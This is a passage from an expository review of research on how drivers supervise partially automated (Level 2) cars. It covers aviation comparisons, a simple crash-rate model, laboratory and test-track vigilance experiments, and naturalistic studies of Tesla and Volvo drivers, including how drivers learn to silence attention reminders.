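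In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016), Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins apply the aviation argument to cars. The main difference is that drivers have less time to respond. In his summary of the paper, Norman writes that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, by which time a car at 60 miles an hour has gone about 900 feet. Airline pilots can take minutes to understand a problem, but at cruising altitude, five or six miles up, they have that long. Drivers have much less training and may have only a fraction of a second to react. Norman calls the legal requirement that they be ready to take over "very misguided".

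The time a driver needs to respond depends on what went wrong and whether they were paying attention, so ten seconds is not a fixed limit. A driver who is already watching the road when the car fails to brake for a lorry can press the brake without first diagnosing the fault. Koopman says the quickest responses take a fraction of a second, while complex situations that require thought can easily take tens of seconds.

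One of the paper's aviation examples was also wrong, though its argument about cars does not depend on it. The three authors had written that the automation of an Airbus A320 fought its crew in 1988 and flew the aircraft into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly at an air show. Norman published a correction admitting that they had repeated rumours without rereading the accident report.

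### When fewer errors mean more crashes

Norman has summed up the 1990 argument by saying that automation was most dangerous "when it was mostly there". Some arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows when this would be true of a supervised car.

A *critical failure* is a system error that ends in a crash unless the driver corrects it, and the *miss probability* is the chance that the driver fails to correct it in time. Then:

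**crashes per mile from system errors = critical failures per mile × miss probability**

Suppose people driving without automation crash once every 500,000 miles. If a supervised car has a critical failure every 1,000 miles, its driver faces 500 failures over that distance and can miss only one, or 0.2%, without doing worse than a driver without automation. If the car has a critical failure every 100,000 miles, its driver faces five and can miss one, or 20%.

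| Miles between critical failures | How often the driver meets one, at 12,000 miles a year | Share the driver can miss and still match the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 times a year | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | About once a year | 2% |
| 100,000 | About once in 8 years | 20% |
| 500,000 | About once in 42 years | 100% |

The driver of the more reliable car can miss a hundred times as large a share of failures without missing more of them over the same period. But this driver faces a failure only about once every eight years, and so gets much less practice than the driver of the less reliable car, who faces one every month.

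Suppose the driver of the less reliable car misses 0.1% of its failures. The car then crashes once every million miles, half as often as the baseline. If the driver of the more reliable car has stopped paying attention and misses 50% of its failures, that car crashes once every 200,000 miles. It crashes five times as often as the less reliable car, even though its system fails a hundredth as often.

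If the second driver misses only 5% of failures, the more reliable car is safer instead. It crashes once every two million miles, half as often as the less reliable car, although its driver is 50 times as likely to miss any given failure. If the second driver misses 10%, the two cars are equally safe, because that driver is 100 times as likely to miss a failure but failures are 100 times rarer.

Better automation therefore makes a car more dangerous only when the share of failures that drivers miss rises faster than the number of failures falls. Bainbridge, Norman and Endsley give good reasons to expect that share to rise, but their arguments do not establish how fast. So evidence that drivers supervise a better system less well is not enough to show that the system is less safe.

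At worst, a supervising driver misses every failure, as a sleeping driver would. In this model, even a car with a sleeping driver does no worse than the baseline once critical failures occur less than once every 500,000 miles. The dangerous range is where a car fails more often than that, but still too rarely to keep its driver alert.

Drivers cannot easily tell whether they are in this range. Someone who meets a critical failure every eight years cannot learn from experience whether they would catch 95% of them or half. A manufacturer could estimate the miss probability from its whole fleet, provided it could tell which drivers' interventions had prevented a crash. A fleet of 100,000 such cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, would have 12,000 critical failures annually.

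### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every crash equally, whether it scrapes a bumper or kills someone. Norman gives the American death rate in 2014 as roughly one per 100 million vehicle miles. To stay at or below that rate, a driver supervising a car that makes a potentially fatal error every 100,000 miles could miss at most 0.1% of those errors. Without a supervisor, the car could make such an error at most once every 100 million miles.

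A single miss probability also leaves out differences between failures. Some swerves may be too sudden for even an attentive professional driver to correct, and Koopman regards these as design defects. Failures may also cluster at a particular junction or in fog, where a driver could learn to expect them.

Many crashes have nothing to do with system errors. A driver may cause one by braking when the car was behaving correctly, or another motorist may rear-end the car. But the system may also prevent crashes that the driver would have caused alone. A driver who has lost practice may crash more often with the feature switched off. Comparing a supervised car with ordinary driving requires counting all of these and using a baseline from the same kinds of road.

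Designers can also change the miss probability, which the formula takes as given. On Norman's account, a car that kept its driver well informed would be easier to supervise at the same failure rate. Driver monitoring might have a similar effect. A carmaker could then halve the failures without making the driver worse at catching the rest.

### Do people recover less well from more automation?

The broadest evidence on this comes from Linda Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared people working with at least two *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital system that flags abnormal symptoms and recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than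 one that only flags the symptoms.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expected that with more automation, people would do better while the system works and worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis supported it. The team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51), worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and lower situation awareness (−0.29).

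The harm was greatest when automation went from only supplying information to choosing actions. Across that change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Every Level 2 feature chooses actions, since it decides how to steer and when to slow down.

These results support the direction of the theory, but they can't be used to estimate the numbers in the crash formula. A rank correlation doesn't show whether misses double or rise 500-fold. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, while the stop-sign example depends on how rarely it fails. Taking over after a breakdown is also a different test from noticing a mistake by a system that still seems to be working.

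In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the pattern holds in complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that these four offered little support for the pattern. In one of them, which tested air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on any measure. This evidence against the pattern is also thin, because the comparison included performance after a breakdown for only one of the four groups, the controllers.

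Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) followed with an experiment in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness had been predicted to fall with more automation, but it rose. The expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

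Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that a valve in the plant stuck while the computerized procedure system that helped the operators kept working, so the study didn't test how crews cope when the automation fails. Similarly, a burst tyre while lane centring worked normally would reveal little about how drivers cope when lane centring itself goes wrong. They also object that the study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did indicate more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Finally, the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues still accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real work.

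Jamieson and Skraaning also question the usefulness of automation levels in general. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels. Several airlines dropped it after finding that pilots combined autopilot functions in ways that did not fit a single hierarchy. They also note that J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking, even though such braking controls the car's motion, and wonder how well such a simplification can guide design and regulation.

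Drivers fall between the two groups in this dispute. They have years of experience on the road, as the nuclear crews had in their plants, but may have no more training with the automation than a student gets in a laboratory. They also usually supervise alone. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work, and following a lane on an empty motorway is closer to that than running a reactor is. The nuclear results are therefore weak evidence that drivers will escape the effect. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies of partly automated driving have produced mixed findings on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

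## Experiments on people supervising automation

In an experiment, researchers decide when the automation fails, so they can measure how many people notice and how long they take. This is hard to do on public roads, where nobody knows in advance which car will make a mistake. But the failures in experiments are staged, and they usually come far more often than they would in traffic.

### Watching for rare signals

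In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test of vigilance for British military personnel. They watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they caught and the longer they took to report them, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that people did better with shorter working periods, breaks or feedback. Amphetamines also helped in the short term. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour comes from this research.

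Reporting a double step that happened is a *hit*, failing to report one is a *miss*, and reporting one that did not happen is a *false alarm*. Hits need to be considered alongside false alarms, because someone who reports every movement of the pointer will never miss a double step. If both fall, the watcher may only have become more reluctant to respond. If hits fall while false alarms stay level, the watcher has become worse at telling double steps from ordinary movements.

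Mackworth's watchers had to spot repeated signals, but a car may go years without a critical failure. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the driver's situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one alongside other work. Among those with the simple task and those with other work to do, more people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex task did equally well in both periods, so the decline is common but does not always happen.

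In earlier work by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants monitored automation whose reliability was either constant or variable. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. The researchers attributed this to *complacency*, meaning that people check a system less once it has worked well for a while. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

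That last result is somewhat encouraging for Level 2, since J3016 gives the driver no work besides driving and supervising. In practice, though, a driver whose car steers itself can easily find something else to do. The experimenters assigned the competing tasks in the laboratory, but drivers choose their own, and a phone is more tempting when the car performs steadily.

### Forty minutes in a simulated car

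For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Texas Tech University ran a vigilance test in a simulated automated car. Participants watched for 40 minutes for hazards that the automation would not detect. They caught fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. According to a press release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful.

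The same team then repeated the drive with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, and varied how hard it was to keep watch. The car held 60 miles an hour on a straight road in fog. Grey cars waited at the junctions, and about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw a car sticking out. Each car was visible for only a third of a second. Half the participants passed a car every two seconds and half every four. For some, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road, while for others the side was random.

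Detection was best in the first ten minutes. Hits fell by 20% over the drive when cars came quickly on random sides, and by 6% when they came slowly on alternating sides. False alarms also fell, possibly because dangerous cars had been more common in the practice drive and participants began the real one too ready to press. To separate caution from ability, the researchers calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well a person tells dangerous cars from safe ones. Sensitivity fell too, so drivers became worse at the task as well as more reluctant to press.

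Greenlee's team took this as evidence that supervision wears drivers out by demanding too much, rather than by boring them. If so, drivers need less to do or a rest, whereas bored drivers might benefit from having more to do. More frequent and less predictable cars led to more misses, but the decline over time did not differ significantly between the conditions, and even the slower condition showed drivers 15 cars a minute. An empty motorway at night demands much less than that, so the experiment doesn't show whether boredom is the bigger problem there.

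Drivers also tire when driving manually, so experiments have to separate the effect of automation from the effect of a long drive. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) compared automated and manual driving over 40 minutes in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to a summary in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), the study found no significant overall difference in how well people perceived hazards. With automation, however, they gave more false alarms as the drive progressed and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. This suggests that a short test could miss the difference, but it does not show that supervising drivers see less overall.

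Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* reports a simulator study in which people drove about six kilometres with and without automation. With automation, they were slower to recognize hazards but overestimated how aware and ready to respond they were. If that holds on real roads, telling drivers to take over when they feel unready would not help much.

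### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

In Greenlee's experiments the driver only had to press a button. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would intervene in a real car on a Swedish test track. The 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed driving automation or worked as a test driver. For half an hour the car followed another vehicle almost faultlessly at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, leaving about three seconds before impact. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle from a bend, 14 seconds before they reached it.

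In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 people minimal instructions. They said the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but asked the participants to supervise it anyway. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. The longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when a stationary balloon car appeared ahead. The test car braked for it automatically. Only six people steered around it, and five of those waited until the car had begun to brake.

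These instructions came close to telling drivers they could relax, so in the next two experiments the researchers gave drivers much more help and did not let the car brake. In the second, 16 drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their responsibility to supervise. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a warning if the driver looked away for too long. In the third, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, where they were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

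| Instructions | What the reminders required | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 |
| Half an hour of training | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Half an hour of training | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 15 | 3 |
| Half an hour of training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Half an hour of training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 15 | 5 |

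The reminders in the second experiment worked as intended. No driver looked away for more than eight seconds, and most drivers in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel before the conflict. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel and were doing everything that a driver monitoring system of this kind can check.

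Many of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realized too late that it would not. One, who had thought the car would avoid the bag, said, "I was almost on my way to steer". Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they have to act, as well as see the hazard. On a seven-point scale, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But the drivers who crashed gave their ratings afterwards, and someone who has just failed to steer may well explain the failure as trust in the car.

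Attention still seems to have mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. The paper's summary describes all 21 as crashing with their eyes on the object, which is accurate for the five in the second experiment but not quite accurate for the others. The results better support the view that a driver monitoring system can prevent crashes caused by looking away but not those that happen while drivers are looking at the object.

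The second experiment also included an earlier test, in which the car drifted into the next lane after about 15 minutes. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Despite this warning, five drivers later crashed into the garbage bag. When a driver did nothing about the drift, the car eventually steered back by itself, which may have taught some drivers that the car corrects its own mistakes.

The paper presents its results as confirming Bainbridge's irony that better automation makes people worse supervisors. The results fit that view, but the experiment could not test it because every group had a car that drove almost perfectly. To show that reliability caused the misses, the researchers would have needed a comparison group whose car made regular mistakes. Some people driving without automation would presumably also hit a garbage bag revealed three seconds ahead, but the experiment does not show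 how many because no group drove the same route manually.

### When the car asks for help

Much of the research on automated driving concerns a different situation, in which the car tells the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Take-over time usually runs from the car's request until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. The studies' mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

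*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that people took over faster in urgent situations, after practice in the same experiment, and when they were not holding a device or looking at something else. They were also faster when they could hear or feel the request to take over than when it was visual or there was no request. Individual times varied more in situations where the average time was long. Designers who allow only for the average driver will therefore leave too little time for slower drivers, especially in those situations.

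These times are not a good guide to Level 2, where a car may fail without warning, which is called a *silent failure*. A driver who hears an alarm may be looking at a phone, but knows to act. After a silent failure, the driver has to notice that something is wrong and then decide whether the car is about to correct it. Many of the drivers in the Swedish experiments lost their time on that decision. An average take-over time also leaves out drivers who never respond, who matter most after a silent failure.

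*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) is about silent failures, in which the system's model of the road does not match the actual hazard, so it does not ask the driver to take over. In one earlier experiment it reviews, by Louw and colleagues, lane keeping failed silently, and drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than people who had been driving manually.

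### Hands on the wheel, hands off

Regulators have begun to allow hands-free Level 2 driving, so it matters more whether holding the wheel helps. The Swedish results suggest that it does not, but *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) found that it helped a lot after a silent failure. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after the failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Every hands-on driver gave some input before the car drifted across the lane boundary.

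The two results may differ because the drivers had to do different things. In the British experiment the car was drifting, which a driver holding the wheel can more easily notice and correct. In the Swedish experiment the car kept its lane perfectly on the way to the obstacle, so the driver could not feel anything wrong through the wheel. Holding the wheel may help a driver catch a steering error but not help much when the car fails to respond to something on the road. Under J3016, the driver is responsible for handling both.

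Hands-free driving does not necessarily make people look away more. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* reports that a German project compared hands-off with hands-on systems and found that drivers' visual attention was no worse in hands-off mode. The project was funded by the German carmakers' association, whose members want to sell these systems. The finding does not conflict with the slower steering in the British study, because drivers can watch the road equally well in both modes and still take longer to act in hands-off mode.

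### Supervising on city streets

Most of these experiments took place on roads with little traffic. Lee and colleagues, a team from the University of Leeds and Jaguar Land Rover, put 48 regular drivers on a simulated urban road at 30 miles an hour. Each person did one manual drive and one with hands-off automation by day, and one of each after dark. Each drive took about nine minutes and included six events, such as a pedestrian walking out of a side alley. Three of the events turned into real hazards, while in the other three the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the oncoming car waited.

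Drivers noticed the real hazards equally early in both modes but responded later with automation. In manual driving they reacted about 0.6 seconds before the pedestrian on the left became a hazard, and with automation about 0.4 seconds afterwards, a delay of about a second. The delay was also about a second for an oncoming car that turned across their path, and 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right. At the speed they were travelling, a car covers 13 metres in a second. With automation, drivers were also less likely to respond to the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb, which suggests that they were less cautious about people who might step out.

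Trust cannot easily explain the delay, because the researchers had told everyone that the car could not respond to any hazard. Part of the delay may come from the experiment's rule that participants keep the automation on as much as possible. This gave them a reason to wait until they were sure, whereas manual drivers had no such reason to wait before easing off the accelerator. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction. Manual drivers steer all the time, so some of their early reactions may have been ordinary steering. Both effects would make automation look worse than it is.

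This experiment's urban setting makes it the closest of the experiments to a door-to-door feature, but the simulated car only held its lane and speed, and its driver knew to handle every pedestrian without the car's help. A driver supervising a door-to-door feature has to notice the rare pedestrian the car misses. None of these experiments tested that, although carmakers already sell such features.

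### Giving up the steering

J3016 gives drivers the same duties whether the car controls only its speed or steers as well. A direct test of whether the two jobs are equally hard would give one group adaptive cruise control and another group both adaptive cruise control and lane centring, then have both systems fail in the same way without warning. The consultancy Visual Expert cites a 2014 study by Shen and Neyens for the claim that complacency increases with the level of automation. This second-hand summary is weak support for a claim so important to the case against the levels.

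There is indirect evidence that automating the steering matters. Lee and colleagues describe an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automated steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but steered less steadily once they had taken over and left less time before a collision. Automating the steering seems to change how people look at the road as well as relieving them of some work.

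When adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, fails silently, drivers take longer to brake than they do in manual driving. The problem therefore already exists at Level 1, and the step to Level 2 probably makes it worse, though how much worse is an open question.

### How far the results carry to the road

These experiments can separate causes. Greenlee's team randomly assigned drivers to frequent or infrequent events, so the extra misses among drivers who faced frequent events were very probably due to the frequency. No amount of crash data could establish that as cleanly. The experiments' percentages are much less reliable as estimates of what happens in traffic.

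These experiments differ from real driving most clearly in how often things go wrong. In the Texas follow-up, a dangerous car appeared every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the group. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how much control 24 drivers felt they had over a car with automated steering. The researchers told the drivers to expect mistakes, and in every automated trial, which lasted about 103 seconds, the car headed for a motorcycle without warning. People who expect a failure soon have good reason to watch for it, so such experiments probably underestimate how many failures drivers would miss in a car that almost never fails.

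Some of the tasks, however, use artificially difficult signals, which make a decline easier to measure but probably exaggerate how many hazards a driver would miss. A car on a real road is usually visible for longer than a third of a second, and a driver does not often have to judge whether it protrudes by 38 centimetres. In a review of vigilance research, Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used in driving experiments, and major differences between simulator and on-road studies.

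Half an hour is also a short time to learn to trust a car. An owner who has commuted for a year without incident may check it less than any of these participants did, in which case the experiments overestimate how well people supervise. But an owner may also have learned where the car struggles. Short experiments miss both effects. Complacency is likely to have the larger effect when failures are rare and follow no pattern.

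Experiments that stage a single surprise, as most of the Swedish ones did, avoid the problem of frequent failures but produce only one observation per person. With 76 drivers, the 28% crash rate has a margin of error from about 19% to 39%. Groups of 15 are too small to show whether having hands on the wheel made a moderate difference in either direction. People also tend to respond worst to a first failure, so the result may overstate how often they would miss later ones. The response to a first failure is still the relevant measure for failures that happen once in many years.

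Two researchers were in the car, so drivers probably behaved better than they would have alone, which would reduce the number of crashes. But some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and they might have tried harder to avoid a real car. It is difficult to say which effect is larger.

The 28% applies to only one kind of failure, which the researchers designed to leave the driver about three seconds to respond. If drivers missed every kind of critical failure at that rate, then by the crash formula a car would need to go about 140,000 miles between critical failures to match a baseline of one crash every 500,000 miles.

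## Drivers observed on public roads

Someone who commutes in a Level 2 car for a month has time to get used to it, unlike someone who drives one for half an hour on a test track. Researchers study such commuters by fitting cars with cameras and recording ordinary trips for weeks or months. These *naturalistic* studies can show what drivers do over many uneventful miles, but because researchers don't stage failures, the recordings seldom include a dangerous one.

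Much of the evidence comes from a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that combines video and audio with data from the car (*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, 2017). Some participants borrow a car from the researchers, while others drive their own.

### First experiences with Autopilot

In 2017 Mica Endsley, who described the automation conundrum, published a record of her six months driving a Tesla Model S. She reported confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected interactions between modes, and susceptibility to distraction. One driver's experience cannot show how common these problems are. But Endsley had them despite having studied them professionally, so warning drivers about them may not be enough.

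In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people each driving a Model S for about 40 minutes on English motorways and main roads, with a safety driver beside them. Autopilot at the time displayed a warning after 60 seconds with both hands off the wheel and added a sound 15 seconds later. Eleven of the 12 drivers received at least one warning, and five kept their hands off long enough to trigger the sound.

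One driver seemed to be watching the road but missed the message on the display, looked confused when the tone sounded, and took the wheel only after the safety driver stepped in. Four drivers lost track of whether Autopilot was on. One of them wanted to see if the car would take an exit by itself but accidentally switched Autopilot off by moving the wheel slightly. The driver's hands were still hovering, and nobody was steering. The driver noticed only that the car had not taken the exit, and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

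Banks and colleagues put the total hands-free time at 21.75 minutes in about eight hours of driving. That total equals the time needed to set off the 20 warnings and seven tones they counted, so it leaves out every hands-free stretch of less than a minute. The researchers saw drivers use their free hands for only three side tasks, one of which was drinking coffee for about 11 seconds.

Banks and colleagues conclude that cars should either leave the driver in charge of steering or speed, or do without the driver altogether. Twelve short drives are limited evidence for abolishing Level 2, and the researchers had prompted drivers to hand over and take back control for a different study. Without eye tracking, they also could not tell how closely the hands-free drivers were watching the road. The mode confusion is harder to dismiss, because a Level 2 driver has to do whatever the system is not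 doing, and cannot do that without knowing whether the system is on.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that researches and rates car safety, worked with MIT on a longer trial, reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021). Ten volunteers borrowed a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a basic Level 2 feature that adds lane centring. At first they behaved much the same with and without automation. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month with Pilot Assist they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, which meant handling a phone or the car's electronics, or taking both hands off the wheel.

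In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed these ten drivers again (group A) and added 19 more. Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project. Group B drove after the first update, which kept lane centring active through more bends and past more exits. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The data cover 8,619.5 miles driven above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

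The table gives the share of time drivers spent handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming or dealing with some other object.

| Group and period | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
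| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously with Pilot Assist and then more than tripled their side activities. Group C spent about a third of its time on them from the start. These percentages are based on less data than the total mileage suggests. All 29 drivers together used Pilot Assist for only 31.5 hours, and group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving. This combined measure differed significantly between Pilot Assist and manual driving only for group B in the second fortnight and group C in the first.

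It is also unclear why group C was so different. Its members were recruited under different rules and drove more than twice as much as members of either other group. Their training also emphasized the benefits of the systems, while the other groups heard more about the limits. Any of these differences could matter as much as the software.

Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. The rise over the month could mean that they came to trust it, or that they learned to wait until it was on before eating. In the second case, automation would be changing when people eat at the wheel more than how often they do it. Reagan and colleagues point out that, all else being equal, doing such things should be safer with lane centring than without it, and that it is unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall.

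The column for adaptive cruise control shows how drivers behave when the car controls its speed but does not steer. J3016 gives drivers the same duties at Level 1 and Level 2, but Koopman expects them to disengage once the car takes over the steering. In the 2021 trial, drivers using adaptive cruise control were no more disengaged than in manual driving as the weeks went on. In the larger study, the changes with adaptive cruise control were smaller than those with Pilot Assist and went in no consistent direction. These results modestly support Koopman, based on about 21 hours with adaptive cruise control and 31.5 with Pilot Assist in two borrowed cars.

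Drivers of other cars have behaved similarly. In 2021 Morando and colleagues at MIT studied where Tesla drivers looked and how they held the wheel from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. Reagan and colleagues count this among several studies in which drivers with partial automation spent significantly more time looking down or inside the car. They add that the Tesla drivers went hands-free much more than the Volvo drivers did. However, part of the difference between glances just before and just after a driver switches Autopilot off may come from the road, because a driver who takes over for a busy exit has good reason to look ahead more.

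### Learning how the reminders work

Most Level 2 cars remind drivers to pay attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders over a month with a Tesla Model 3. When Autopilot detected too little turning force on the steering wheel, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and stayed off for the rest of the trip. At the time, Autopilot did not use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring.

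Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of these reminders at the first, silent stage. During the month, first-stage reminders rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it became unpleasant. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

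Drivers learned to do what stopped the reminders. Usually they nudged the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, and in 14% of cases they turned a scroll wheel on it. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers can be trained to believe that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Many of the reminders were also mistaken by Tesla's own standard. Of the first-stage reminders where the video showed the driver's hands, 52% came when at least one hand was already on the wheel. A resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register. The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from traffic. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder but 56% during it, mostly because they looked at the central screen, where it appeared.

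In the footage around first-stage reminders, drivers spent a larger share of the time with no hands on the wheel in the fourth week than in the first, by 33 percentage points. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points. Mueller and colleagues coded only the reminders and about ten seconds before and after each, so these increases may not hold for whole trips.

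Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, 12 of them for one driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases after only two seconds. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. That is plausible, though the evidence comes largely from one driver. Drivers evidently form habits in response to the car within a week or so, and earlier or better-aimed reminders might lead to more useful ones.

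### The case for vigilant drivers

A driver who eats lunch on a clear motorway may still take over when necessary. The best-known evidence for this is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), which examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements in the MIT recordings. About 8,700 of them involved a "tricky situation", meaning one that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed the recordings of these situations until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the situation or responded to it in time. They judged the driver vigilant in every case.

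The critics' laboratory evidence mostly concerns people who have to watch whatever the experimenter shows them. Fridman's team defined *functional vigilance* more broadly, as a driver's ability both to notice critical signals and to decide when to let the car drive and when to take over. Someone who switches Autopilot off before roadworks is vigilant by this definition, even if they could not keep spotting Mackworth's double steps for half an hour. This is a fair point in the drivers' favour, since they are free to turn the feature off.

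According to *MIT Study*, a summary by a reader, Rei, on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of the tricky situations. They responded in time to another 4.5% that were already under way, and the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". One participant in the discussion below the summary wrote that Autopilot coped badly with the crests of hills and used to follow the wrong line of paint into exits, so these were places to watch. Drivers who know such weak spots handle predictable failures well, but only about 390 cases tested whether drivers would respond quickly to a situation they had not anticipated.

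Even with no misses in 390 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.8%. In the earlier illustration, the driver of a car with a critical failure every 1,000 miles could miss no more than 0.2% of those failures. The comparison is rough, because many tricky situations would not have ended in a crash. The absence of crashes is even weaker evidence. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot (34.8% of 323,384). At the earlier assumed rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, people driving that distance without automation would have about a one in five chance of a crash.

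Because the study looked for lapses among disengagements, it could also catch a missed hazard only if something other than the driver's reaction to it switched Autopilot off. If a driver fails to notice a hazard, Autopilot stays on, and another motorist happens to brake, the event never enters the sample.

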